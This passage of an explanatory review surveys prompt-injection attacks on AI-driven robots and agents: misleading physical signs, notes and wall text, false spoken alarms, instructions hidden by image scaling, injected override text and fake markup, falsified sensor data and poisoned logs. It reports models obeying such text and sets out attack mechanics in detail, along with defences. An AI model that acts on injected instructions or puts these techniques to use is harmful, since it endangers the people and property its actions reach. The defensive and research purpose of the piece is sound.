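| Small car, sign on the obstacle | 4.28% | 87.76% | 17.40% | 54.29% |
| Small car, sign beside the obstacle | 4.28% | 92.50% | 17.40% | 42.14% |

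InternVL often made the dangerous choice without any sign. On the DriveLM pictures it did so a third of the time, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o rarely erred without a sign, but the signs reversed most of its decisions. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's ability to read text better. If they are right, robots that read better are easier to hijack with signs, much as voice assistants seemed to become easier to hijack with sound when they understood speech better.

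UC Santa Cruz's announcement of the work, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, gives a success rate of 95.5% for CloudTrack. The paper's introduction gives the same figure, but the highest rate in its results tables is 92.5%.

The real vehicle was a small robotic car in a university corridor, with a second car blocking its way. GPT-4o chose commands based on photographs that the car's camera took under varied lighting and from varied positions. It gave the command to drive on for 4.28% of the photographs without a sign and 87.76% of those with a printed sign on the blocking car. These percentages measure the model's commands, not collisions.

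In explaining one such decision, GPT-4o described the other car and the sign on it, and noted that moving forward could cause a collision. It then recommended moving forward because the sign suggested that this was safe. Sharper vision would not have helped, since the model had already identified both the obstacle and the danger. A separate collision check that ignored text could still have stopped the car.

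The researchers also ran complete drone flights in AirSim, a flight simulator. The drone had to choose between landing on a clear roof and landing on one covered in debris, and without a sign it always chose the clear one. A sign declaring the debris-covered roof safe made it choose that roof in 92% of runs. The model explained that the clear roof looked empty but lacked any explicit indication of safety, so it treated the missing sign as a reason not to land there.

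Real road signs did little to prevent the attack. In one test, GPT-4o recommended stopping at a real stop sign, but recommended turning left after the researchers added a false sign nearby. The attack also worked with signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English, so a passer-by who doesn't know the language might miss it even though the text is in plain view.

### Wording matters more than appearance

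Burbano and colleagues optimised the signs' wording and colours separately to compare their effects. Signs with optimised colours but unoptimised wording diverted GPT-4o's landings in 6.3% of cases. Optimised wording in plain colours did so in 25.5%, and optimising both did so in 72.75%. For CloudTrack with the same model, the figures were 0%, 86.54% and 92%. Optimising only the wording was more effective than optimising only the colours on all three tasks and with both models.

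The unoptimised wording in the comparison was either SceneTAP's phrase or a random one from the list, and a different poor phrase might have given a different gap. The landing result also shows that a sign's appearance can matter a great deal once the words are right. Alvaro Cardenas, a co-author of the paper, told UC Santa Cruz that the team is still trying to understand why the model's answers vary. A developer who tests a drone only with plain black-and-white signs could underestimate the danger by a factor of almost three.

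### Plain notes on a robot arm's table

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, used no search. They put ordinary paper notes on a table at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, where a robot arm was supposed to sort plastic fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. They photographed the table from above and gave each picture and the operator's order to a VLM. The model returned a plan, which the arm did not carry out.

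The researchers tested three models with three table layouts, three versions of the order and 21 notes, one of which was a harmless greeting. Each model therefore faced 189 different situations. Repeating each one ten times brought the total to 5,670 trials, but the models were set to vary their answers as little as possible, so the repeats were nearly identical and added little evidence.

The 20 hostile notes produced the attacker's outcome in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The greeting never produced it, and neither did notes worded as generic labels, such as a claim that one spot was the usual collection point. Notes that cited a system, an operator or a safety rule as their authority succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the order, but in no more than 13.3% with Qwen.

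The failure of the labels seems to conflict with the landing experiment, where simply stating that a roof was safe worked very well. The results probably differ because the drone had to choose a roof itself, so any information about safety could change its decision. In Singapore, the operator had already named the basket or the sorting rule, and an attacker had to override that order.

Attacks on Gemini succeeded more often when the operator gave more detailed orders. They succeeded in 21.3% of trials when the operator only named the basket, and in 41.2% when the operator spelled out the whole sorting rule. One group of notes, which replaced the sorting rule with a different one, worked on Gemini in 38% of trials when the order contained a rule and never worked when it didn't.

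### Noticing a note and obeying it

Samarakoon and colleagues also searched the models' explanations for references to the note. Almost every successful attack (99.9%) came with such a reference, which lets them split the attack success rate into two factors:

P(success) ≈ P(mentions the note) × P(obeys it, given that it mentions it)

For GPT-4o, this gives 0.351 × 0.767 ≈ 0.27. The table shows both factors for each model, followed by the attack success rate with no defence and with each of the three defences tested.

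| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the note | 35.1% | 52.1% | 24.2% |
| Obeys it, if it mentions it | 76.7% | 56.4% | 20.7% |
| Attack success, no defence | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| With a warning in the prompt | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| With a second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| With all text masked | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o and Gemini had similar attack success rates for different reasons. GPT-4o mentioned fewer notes but obeyed about three-quarters of those it mentioned, while Gemini mentioned more and obeyed a smaller share of them. If an update made GPT-4o notice every note but obey them just as readily, its attack success rate would rise from 27% to about 77%. A low rate can therefore result from the model overlooking notes, which won't protect it once the model improves or the attacker prints a larger sign.

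The first row of the table probably understates how often the models read the notes. The required answer format put the explanation after the chosen basket, so a model could read a note, disregard it and never mention it in its explanation.

The warning told the model to ignore any instructions in the scene. It worked almost perfectly for Gemini, but GPT-4o still obeyed two of the notes every time the order contained the sorting rule. The second check used a fresh call to the same model to compare the plan with the operator's order. That call received the same picture, so the note could mislead the model again. Most of the remaining failures involved notes worded as safety or authority messages.

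Masking used text-recognition software to find all writing in the picture and cover it with a plain colour. It stopped every attack in the test, and the models still sorted the fruit correctly. But sorting plastic fruit requires no reading, and Samarakoon and colleagues acknowledge that the defences may not work for a robot that has to read shelf labels, food packaging or medicine bottles.

### Harmful orders on the walls of simulated homes

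*The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether text in a room could get a robot to plan something its model should refuse, such as hurting someone or breaking things. In the main test, the owner gave no order. The only instruction was text that the researchers added to pictures of simulated homes, on a wall, a table, the floor or the camera lens.

They generated 3,957 harmful instructions and used a program to rewrite each one until a stand-in model accepted it. GPT-4o judged that the instructions led to a harmful plan 75% of the time with Qwen3-VL, 59% with GPT-4o and 21% with Claude 3.5. Two existing defences lowered Qwen3-VL's rate only to 52% and 65%. The choice of surface made almost no difference. Claude's low rate may partly reflect poor planning, since it completed only 22% of ordinary tasks, but Gemini 2.0 Flash planned about as badly and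 still produced harmful plans 56% of the time.

Harmful instructions that nobody had rewritten succeeded 29% of the time when given directly to the model as a request, and 57% of the time when they appeared as text in the room. Safety training that teaches a model to refuse a user's harmful request seems to carry over only partly to the same request written on a wall. Li, Kang and colleagues did not test real robots, so the percentages are for plans the model produced.

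Many of the models in these studies are now old, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash, and InternVL2.5. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of wearable devices, included the newer Gemini 3 Flash among its 12 models. False text worked best there when the model had to make a judgement or give practical guidance, such as whether stairs were safe or how to reach the exit. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, so their percentages are poor estimates of how today's best systems would behave.

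### From one robot to its teammates

A notice can also affect a robot that never saw it. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) simulated two robots in a kitchen, with GPT-4o-mini choosing both robots' next actions in a single call. The system could not read text in images, so they simulated that step by adding a fake notice to one robot's list of observations. According to the notice, a mug and an egg were contaminated and had to be broken.

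Bob took part in the sabotage in all five runs when only Alice received the notice, but Alice never did when only Bob received it. Nagaraja and colleagues suggest that, because Alice comes first in the prompt, the model chose Alice's action before it reached Bob's notice. That doesn't fit well with a single call to the model, since a language model processes the whole prompt before it writes any action. Perhaps the model tended to give the extra work to the second robot. When both received the notice, Bob made an average of 7.2 attempts at sabotage and Alice 2.4.

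In a later experiment, giving each robot separate model calls cut the spread from Alice to Bob from 60% of runs to zero. The shared set-up behind the 60% figure had given 100% earlier, which shows how much results vary with only five runs. The separation was incomplete because the robots shared a memory, and a notice that presented the sabotage as a way to protect the food Bob was carrying still worked in one run of five. In 13 of the 30 multi-robot attack runs, the team both carried out the sabotage and finished its assigned job, so an owner who checked only whether the job was done would have missed the sabotage.

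### Signs that a robot has to heed

Masking all text would have prevented most of these attacks, but it would also hide stop signs, wet-paint notices and bleach labels. Burbano and colleagues point out that robotic taxis already struggle with road workers who direct traffic with handheld signs. A home robot could accept orders only from members of the household, but no one can register in advance everyone who might hold up a legitimate sign on the street.

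*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a sign telling a car to turn right. The car should obey the sign if it stands in front of a roadblock. If the sign belongs to a car park, it has nothing to do with the journey, and if it stands beside a cliff, obeying it could be deadly. A filter that looks only at words cannot distinguish these cases because the wording is the same in all three.

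Seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were tested on image editing and household robot tasks that contained both helpful and misleading text. The models could read the text well but often made little use of it in their plans. Those with better spatial perception were more likely to follow misleading text than helpful warnings. Six existing defences blocked too many of the warnings.

Chang and colleagues propose separating perception from decision-making and using several model agents to assess how far to trust each visual cue in its context. In their tests, this preserved more than 95% of the helpful cues and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%. However, the main evaluation used only 100 robot cases and 250 image-editing cases, and it scored written plans by whether they had moved closer to the goal suggested by the sign or to the user's goal.

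A harder test would use false signs that look identical to helpful ones. For example, one of the helpful cues in the robot data is a notice that a microwave is out of use. An attacker could put the same notice on a working microwave. Since nothing in the picture would show that the notice is false, a careful robot would reasonably believe it and fail to make dinner.

### False alarms that sound like real ones

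Steinberg and Gal (2026) studied a spoken version of this problem in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*. The attacker plays a short safety warning near a home robot, perhaps from a cheap hidden loudspeaker. The warning breaks no rule and contains no harmful request, and a robot that halts is doing what its designers want in an emergency.

The experiments used generated pictures of homes and added the warnings directly to the transcript of what the robot had heard. With an ordinary prompt and the five most effective phrases, the robot stopped in 71% of trials with Gemini 3 Flash, 70.4% with GPT-5-Nano, 45% with InternVL3.5 and 84% with Qwen3-VL. Two different warnings usually worked better than the same one twice. With Qwen3-VL, six of the phrases succeeded 90% of the time in pairs of different warnings and 45.8% of the time when repeated, probably because the model treated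 different warnings as independent evidence.

Models could partly check a warning against the camera image. Averaged over all models and prompts, a false report of a spill on the floor stopped the robot in 2.4% of trials, while a false report of an overheating motor, which a camera cannot see, stopped it in 10.9%.

Steinberg and Gal then tried six defensive prompts. The bluntest, an instruction to distrust everything from the microphone, cut the stop rate to 5% for Gemini, 1.7% for GPT-5-Nano, 30% for InternVL and 10% for Qwen. But response to genuine hazards also fell below 7% on all four models, so a robot with this prompt would usually ignore both the hidden loudspeaker and a person shouting that its arm is about to hit a child.

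Other prompts told the models to trust the microphone only under certain conditions, with inconsistent results. Requiring the camera to confirm any spoken warning lowered Gemini's stop rate from 71% to 13% but raised InternVL's from 45% to 71%. Under a rule to obey only registered voices, Qwen's stop rate was still 94%. The model receives only a transcript, so the voice has to be checked before speech is converted to text.

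Even when full stops became less frequent, the robot did not always continue its task. When prompted to distrust the microphone, Qwen acknowledged the false warning in 88% of trials instead of doing the next step. Stops, needless alerts and acknowledgements together disrupted 98% of trials under attack. Qwen also often stalled without an attack, so the attack accounted for only about 31.5 percentage points of that figure.

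How speech reached the model made a clearer difference. Labelling the attacker's words as coming from an unknown speaker roughly halved InternVL's stop rate, averaged over all phrases and prompts, but did not help Gemini or Qwen. Stop rates were lowest on all four models, between 2.2% and 3.9%, when the owner typed orders and the microphone carried only other speech in the room.

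## Instructions hidden in images that appear only after resizing

In an image-scaling attack, the attacker alters a picture so that it looks ordinary at full size but shows an instruction when software shrinks it for a model. The attack is meant to escape human inspection, because a person can approve the full-size picture without seeing the version the model receives. By contrast, an owner can find a printed sign that misled a robot by looking through the robot's camera footage.

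Software shrinks pictures partly because many vision models accept only a small, fixed size, and cameras usually take larger pictures (*Decamouflage*, 2020). Smaller pictures also take less computation to process. The security company Trail of Bits notes in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) that newer models are less often tied to one size, but the systems around them may still shrink uploaded pictures.

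### One pixel in sixteen

When a program shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height, each block of 4 by 4 pixels becomes a single pixel. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour, copies one pixel from each block and discards the other 15.

A program can shrink a white picture of 8 by 8 pixels to 2 by 2 by copying one pixel from each 4 by 4 block. If an attacker blackens the 4 pixels that will be copied, out of 64, the reduced picture is completely black, but the average brightness of the original only falls from 255 to about 239 (255 is white and 0 is black). In a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, the same method keeps 750,000 of the 12 million pixels. An attacker who sets those pixels controls the whole reduced picture, which has room for a few lines of text.

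Bilinear reduction blends the four nearest pixels, which in this example are the four in the middle of each block. The attacker has to blacken four pixels instead of one, but the other 12 still have no effect. Bicubic reduction uses all 16. In a common version, the weights along each row and column are −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16, so each middle pixel has a weight of (9/16)² ≈ 0.32. The four middle pixels together have a weight of 1.27, and the other 12 have −0.27. If the attacker blackens the middle four and the other 12 are white, the result is 255 × (−0.27), which is below zero, so the program sets it to 0, or black.

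Averaging over the full area gives every pixel in the block the same weight. Four black pixels out of 16 then produce a light grey of about 191, and one produces 239. To get black, the attacker would have to blacken all 16, which anyone could see at full size. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) lists area scaling as a way to prevent the attack.

The attacker also has to keep the full-size picture looking normal. Li and Chen (2022), in *Adversarial RAW*, write the general problem as a search for the altered picture A that minimises

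d₁(S − A) + c · d₂(T − L·A·R)

Here S is the original picture, T is the small picture the attacker wants to appear, and the matrices L and R shrink the image. The functions d₁ and d₂ measure how visible the change is at full size and how far the shrunken result is from T. A larger c makes the hidden picture clearer but leaves more visible traces. The formula does not depend on the AI model, so the attacker needs to know only the scaling method and the final size.

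### From a disguised sheep to a stolen calendar

Xiao and colleagues demonstrated the attack in 2019 on the scaling functions of widely used machine learning software. *Decamouflage* illustrates it with a picture of a sheep that a model classifies as a wolf. In 2020, Quiring and colleagues showed that the attack works because scaling treats pixels unequally, and they proposed defences. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) applied the method to training data, where it can hide a manipulation from anyone who checks the pictures at full size. That paper also describes how to detect the attack by shrinking a picture, enlarging it again and comparing the result with the original.

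These attacks made a model misidentify a picture. By 2025, models could read text in pictures and operate other software, so a hidden picture could contain an instruction. In Trail of Bits' main demonstration, a user uploaded a harmless-looking image to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The assistant had access to Zapier, a service that connects apps such as calendars and email. When the system shrank the image, text appeared that led the assistant to email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker.

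Trail of Bits hid the instructions in dark areas of the picture. It adjusted the pixels that bicubic downscaling weights most heavily, so that the dark background turned red after resizing while the letters stayed black. Image software varies in how it implements each downscaling method, so the researchers first sent test patterns, such as checkerboards and slanted edges, through each system. They could usually identify the system's method from the resulting distortions.

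The theft also required the assistant to act without asking for confirmation. The researchers used the default configuration for Zapier's connection, which approved every tool call automatically. Gemini CLI's own option to skip confirmations is off by default, according to its documentation.

The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, the AI agent Genspark, and Vertex AI Studio, Google's workbench for developers. Vertex AI Studio made the deception easier because it displayed the full-size picture instead of the resized one the model received. Trail of Bits described the calendar theft in detail but did not report comparable damage on the other systems or how often the attack failed.

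The company released Anamorpher, an open-source tool for making and studying such images. Thinkst's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025) summarises a follow-up talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference, which extended the subject to audio conversion and dithering, which imitates colours with patterns of dots.

The original post includes no reply from Google or Genspark and mentions no fix. Google responded differently to two related problems. ITPro's *A flaw in Google's new Gemini CLI tool* reports that after researchers hid a malicious command behind a harmless one in Gemini CLI in July 2025, Google changed the tool to show the commands it tries to run and to require approval for suspicious ones. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* reports that Google declined to fix a flaw involving invisible text in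 emails, which it regarded as social engineering (manipulating a user) rather than a security problem.

### Messages that survive averaging

Zeeshan and Satti (2025) tried to improve the attack in *Chameleon* with a program that repeatedly revises an image based on Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers. Their evidence is weak because they used only 20 images and reported inconsistent figures. The abstract gives a success rate of 84.5%, while the results give 87% and 91% for the two search methods. They also report an average of 23 rounds to success for one method but only about 12 model calls per trial, although each round needs a call.

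In November 2026, Zhao, Ji and colleagues reported a stronger test in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. They trained an image generator to build letters into busy scenes such as foliage or woven fabric, instead of altering selected pixels. The texture breaks up the letters at full size, but shrinking the image smooths out the texture and leaves the letters' broad light and dark shapes.

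An attack counted as successful if a model's description of the picture left out the text at 512 by 512 pixels but included it at 64 by 64. On average, 58.75% of attacks succeeded across GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. The rate fell to 17.68% when the smaller picture was 128 pixels wide, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at 336. The test compared only what models reported at each size, and Zhao and colleagues do not claim that people would miss the text.

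Averaging over the full area, which should defeat the calendar attack, barely affected this one. In a separate test on an older Qwen model, the success rate was 68% without a defence and 67% with area averaging. Blurring the picture also gave 67%, and JPEG compression followed by averaging gave 69%. These defences probably fail because they preserve the broad shapes that carry the message.

Agents that read a hidden instruction usually did not act on it. Zhao and colleagues placed the pictures on web pages that AI agents had to navigate. Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden text in 67.67% of trials, up from 37.33% in the baseline, but took an action the attacker wanted in only 4%, up from 2.33%. GPT-4o took such actions in 3.67% of trials, up from 1.67%. With 300 test cases, these increases are five or six extra actions per model, which could be due to chance.

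### Getting past a real camera

An attacker who controls a stored picture, a camera's firmware or its video feed can set exact pixel values. The camera's image processor might still destroy the hidden pattern when it turns the sensor's raw data into an ordinary picture by filling in colours, removing noise and adjusting tones.

To test whether a hidden picture could survive image processing, Li and Chen altered raw image data, ran it through an open-source image processor and shrank the results. For the main test, they assumed that the attacker could not directly calculate how the processor would transform each change, so they trained a neural network to imitate the processor and used it to plan the changes. A classifier assigned the shrunken pictures from all 100 altered files to the attacker's chosen category.

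Despite the perfect score, the changes for two of the five target pictures slightly exceeded Li and Chen's limit for going unnoticed when bicubic reduction was used. The hidden pictures also showed objects such as animals, not written instructions. Still, the experiment indicates that a hacked camera could deliver this kind of image to an agent.

Applying an average or median filter to the raw data cut the attack's success rate to zero. On a real camera, this would help only if the filter ran after the attacker made the change. An attacker who controlled the firmware might be able to skip the filter or alter the picture afterwards.

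With many robots, though, such an attacker would have little reason to hide the instruction, because a visible one would work just as well if nobody looks at the camera feed. Hiding it is more useful when people see the same images as the AI, such as when an owner reviews clips from a doorbell camera that an AI agent also processes.

An attacker who can only arrange a scene has a much harder job. In the 8-by-8 example, if the pattern lands one pixel to the side, the program copies white pixels and the message disappears. A printed pattern would have to stay lined up with the camera's pixels while the robot moves, and the lens would blur each dot into its neighbours. Sensor noise and compression would also change the pixel values.

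The letters that Zhao and colleagues built into textured scenes seem better suited to a poster, because they don't depend on exact pixels and the digital versions survived blur and compression. They worked best at about 64 pixels, well below the 224-pixel input of some common image classifiers. A poster that fills a quarter of the width of a 224-pixel picture is 56 pixels wide, which is close to the best size. But distance also makes a poster look smaller to people, who might then see the letters too.

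None of these studies put a printed picture in front of a camera, so they don't show whether the attack can work through a physical scene alone. A direct test would be to photograph the same poster from several distances and check whether its message appeared after the robot's normal resizing but not in the full-size photograph. Trail of Bits leaves mobile and edge devices, which run models locally, to future work. It suspects these devices may be more exposed because they more often require fixed image sizes and their standard software includes weaker scaling methods.

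### Previews, size limits and approval

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking them. This attack fails if the model receives the same pixels as the user sees. However, users must then supply smaller pictures, or the model must process larger ones. A robot that photographs its surroundings can't rely on a user to supply smaller pictures, and a camera that delivers a smaller image may have shrunk a larger one. Avoiding resizing also doesn't protect against text that is readable at full size.

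If a system must transform a picture, the company advises showing the user the result. That suits someone who uploads one image to an assistant, but nobody can inspect every frame from a moving robot. A preview of the picture alone may also miss other differences between what people see and what models receive. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave Claude and Codex an algebra quiz as a PDF with five visible questions and a sixth that existed only in the file's extractable text. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the sixth question anyway. A useful preview of that file would have to show the extracted text as well as the page.

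ScaleGuard, a detector by Zhao and colleagues, automatically compares the full-size picture with nine smaller versions, made at three sizes with three reduction methods. It rejects the picture if text appears consistently in the smaller versions but not in the full-size one. An ordinary sign that is readable at full size should therefore pass, whereas a defence that masks all text would hide it.

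The ScaleGuard detector cut the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% and rejected none of 70 clean pictures. After the researchers trained the image generator on pictures that had evaded ScaleGuard, the detector still cut the success rate of new attacks from 42.5% to 15%. With only 70 clean pictures tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 4%. For a robot that checks one picture a second, that would mean a false alarm every 25 seconds on average. The detector also has to process ten versions of every picture, and the paper doesn't report how long that takes.

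Requiring the user to approve consequential actions protects against more kinds of attack, because it doesn't depend on finding the hidden message. Trail of Bits considers such system-wide protection the strongest defence and argues that text in an image should never trigger a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit confirmation. In the calendar case, asking the user to approve emailing the data to an unfamiliar address would have given them a chance to stop the theft.

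Google's *mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes a softer measure, surrounding the prompt with reminders to follow the user's task and ignore instructions in other content. Some attacks that used paper notes on the robot arm's table still succeeded despite a similar warning. A confirmation step outside the model would still work even when the model does not follow the reminders.

A household robot cannot ask for approval before every grasp, so its designers would have to choose which actions need it, such as unlocking a door or turning on a stove. The approval request also has to show the whole action. In the July 2025 flaw that ITPro describes, the researchers put a run of blank space between the harmless command and the malicious one, so a user who read only the beginning would have approved both.

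## False sensor readings that reach the agent as facts

Asking a person to approve an agent's actions works only if that person can tell whether the agent's reasons are true. If a false temperature reading indicates that a boiler is overheating, the agent may ask permission to shut it down, and the owner will probably agree.

Power engineers encountered this problem before language models controlled equipment. In false data injection, an attacker alters measurements so that a system computes the wrong state. Mathematical analysis shows when comparing sensor readings can and cannot expose the attack.

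### Three meters that agree

A grid's control centre receives readings from meters at many places and uses them to calculate quantities it needs, such as the voltage angle at each junction. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, use the standard linear model of this step:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings, x the list of n unknown state variables, and e the meters' errors. The matrix H depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. It converts a state into the readings that perfect meters would give. The control centre then calculates the state that fits the readings best:

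x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The matrix W gives precise meters more weight. To detect bad readings, the control centre compares the actual readings with those that the estimated state would produce, and suspects a fault if

‖z − Hx̂‖ > τ

The difference z − Hx̂ is the residual, and the bars stand for its length. Engineers set the threshold τ according to how many false alarms they can accept.

Suppose three equally precise meters measure the same quantity and read 10.0, 10.1 and 9.9. H is then a column of three ones, and the estimate is the average, 10.0. The residual is (0, 0.1, −0.1), with a length of 0.14. If an attacker adds 5 to the first reading, the average rises to 11.67 and the residual's length to 4.08, which should set off an alarm. If the attacker adds 5 to all three readings, the average rises to 15.0 but the residual's length is still 0.14, so the test gives the same result as it did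 before the attack.

The same thing happens in a grid of any size if the attacker adds a list of changes a = Hc, where c is the error the attacker wants in the state. The new estimate is

x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWHc = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The two Hc terms cancel, so the false readings pass the test whenever the true ones would have. In the example, c is 5 and a is (5, 5, 5). The altered readings are what the meters would have shown if the state had really changed by c, so comparing them with each other can't reveal the attack. A detector needs other information, such as which states are likely at that time of day.

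An attacker who controls only two of the three meters will trigger the alarm, but the response may help the attacker. Some early methods discarded the reading that disagreed most and recalculated. If the readings are 15.0, 15.1 and 9.9, this removes the only true reading and keeps the two false ones. Later methods could handle bad readings that agree with one another, but they still relied on the residual test to detect the problem.

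### What the attacker must know and control

The attacker has to know H and be able to change the right readings, at the meters or on their way to the calculation. The 2009 paper suggests that an attacker could get H by breaking into the control centre. The journal version, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), covers the difficulties in more detail, including that maintenance and breakdowns often change the grid's configuration and that many meters are in guarded substations. It also calls the attack scenarios "plausible", where the earlier paper called them "realistic".

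In a simulated grid with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, changing only 10 meters was enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one chosen state variable. So few meters are enough because each reading depends on only a few state variables, which makes most entries of H zero. When the attacker would accept any error, a program on an ordinary PC took about a tenth of a second to find an attack that required changing at most four meters.

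Protecting a meter forces its entry in a to be zero. In the three-meter example, one protected meter is enough, because an invisible attack has to add the same amount to all three readings. In a larger grid, protection rules out every invisible attack if the protected meters alone determine the whole state, which takes at least n meters in suitable places. An attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find an invisible attack, because fewer than n meters remain outside the attacker's control. Protecting fewer than n meters can still prevent the attacker from causing particular errors.

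These results come from simulations of the linear model, which is less accurate for large grids, so the attack may have less effect there. Liu, Ning and Reiter also point out that experienced operators may notice something odd. If an AI agent takes over the operators' job and accepts the estimate as the true state of the grid, that safeguard is lost unless the designers replace it.

An attacker who doesn't know H may still be able to fake convincing data. Hatami and colleagues warn that generative AI can create physically consistent sensor data, such as thermal readings and lidar scans, that ordinary anomaly detectors accept. They argue that critical systems should check where data came from and whether it fits the physics of the equipment, in addition to running detectors.

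### Commands and readings fed to a simulated robot

In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) tested false commands and false readings on language models that controlled a small wheeled robot in simulation. The robot ran on ROS 2, widely used software that passes messages between a robot's parts. Injected content could reach the model through text recognition, speech recognition or lidar data.

In the main experiment, the robot had to go to one zone, and the attacker used text to try to send it to another. Dorzhiev tested three kinds of text: a plain override with an instruction to ignore earlier ones, a fake system line that imitated a message from the robot's own software, and fake markup that imitated the labels that separate instructions in a model's input. The table shows the attack success rate over 100 runs of each.

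| Model | Parameters | Plain override | Fake system line | Fake markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | about 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 284 billion | 99% | 93% | 61% |

The results show no clear trend with model size. The smallest model and the 70-billion-parameter one obeyed every time, while two models in between resisted the plain override. The models also differ in maker and training, and Dorzhiev tested only one of each size, so the results can't isolate the effect of size. They do show that a large model isn't automatically safe. Dorzhiev suspects that training taught the two resistant models to recognise typical override phrases, which the other two kinds of text don't contain.

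The hundred runs provide less evidence than they appear to because the models were set to vary their answers as little as possible, and 12 of the 15 results are exactly 0% or 100%. DeepSeek's 61% is lower partly because 15 runs ended without an answer when the server was slow, and Dorzhiev counted those as failed attacks. The attack succeeded in 72% of the other 85 runs. Dorzhiev recommends at least 100 runs per attack, but a developer would probably learn more by varying the wording than by repeating the same text.

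Errors in speech recognition offered little protection. For a spoken version of the fake markup, the recogniser had a word error rate of 92% and lost the markup's structure. DeepSeek still went to the wrong zone in 29 of 30 runs, and the other run timed out. Nagaraja and colleagues, who added fake kitchen notices directly to a robot's observations, describe their success rates as an upper bound because real text recognition makes mistakes. The speech result suggests that such mistakes may not lower the rates by much if the main words are recognised correctly.

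Dorzhiev also built a filter. Its first stage looks for suspicious words and patterns and blocks any message that names both zones. A second language model then judges messages that remain doubtful. The filter stopped all the known attacks, so Dorzhiev tried 19 disguised ones, 30 times each. They got past the filter and moved the robot to the wrong zone in 58 of 570 trials (10.2%).

All 58 successes came from two of the disguises. One used a synonym that was missing from the filter's word list and worked every time, and the other split words with hyphens and worked 28 times out of 30. The first stage classified both as clean, so the second model never saw them. An attacker who can try several disguises therefore has a much higher chance of success than 10.2%.

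The rule against naming both zones stopped 11 of the 19 disguises, but it would also block a legitimate order to carry a box from one zone to the other. The test for false alarms would not have revealed this, because each of its 20 harmless orders named only one zone.

### Obstacles that existed only in the data

The lidar test used false distance readings and no commands. One program supplied the false scans. Another divided each scan's 360 readings into eight directions, described each direction as clear or close, and put the description into the model's standing instructions as the robot's current surroundings. A false obstacle in front made the robot turn left. The robot stopped when the scans showed obstacles on all sides, and also when they showed a clear way ahead but obstacles in the other seven directions. The attack succeeded in all 90 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 30 for each pattern.

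Software with access to the robot's internal messages put the false scans into the model's context, and no live sensor was running, even in the simulator. The study therefore doesn't show that anyone can make a physical lidar produce such scans. An outsider without access to the messages would have to do that by creating false laser returns.

The 100% rate is also unsurprising, as Dorzhiev acknowledges. The model had no other information about its surroundings, and turning away from an obstacle is correct if the obstacle is real. A conventional program would have done the same. A more informative test would give the model a camera picture of an empty floor along with the false scan and record which one it acted on.

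An attacker with this level of access could also send commands straight to the motors, but Dorzhiev argues that false readings are harder to notice. The model's commands look normal to a monitor that checks them, and the logs record the robot stopping for an obstacle. Authenticating ROS 2 messages would block the false scans, but authentication is off by default.

The filter didn't examine the lidar channel, and would have found little there if it had. In their survey sorting attacks by trust boundary, Liu and colleagues list the integrity of the world state among the field's less explored topics. They found more defences for it than direct attacks on it, and no shared description of what the attacker can do.

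### A loyal agent with the wrong facts

A filter that looks for commands won't catch a false reading of 9 bar from a pressure sensor, because the reading contains no command. The same was true of the shelf and bin that an intruder swapped in a robot's stored record. To recognise the reading as false, the filter would need the real pressure to compare it with, and the sensor was there to measure that.

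A false sensor reading doesn't change the agent's task. If the owner wants a tank kept at a safe pressure and the sensor falsely shows that the pressure is too high, an agent that opens the valve is doing what the owner asked, even though it may empty a tank that was already safe.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, tested a closely related attack on agents that diagnose and repair computer systems. These agents rely on telemetry, the logs and measurements that a system records about itself. An attacker can carry out the attack through a public website or similar service that records some of what visitors send, without a password or inside knowledge.

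The attacker sends faulty requests, which the system logs as errors along with text from the attacker. This text gives a plausible but false explanation of a fault and proposes a fix, such as returning to an older version of the database software. Further errors then set off an alert. The agent investigates, finds the explanation in the logs and recommends the older version, which has a known security hole that the attacker can use.

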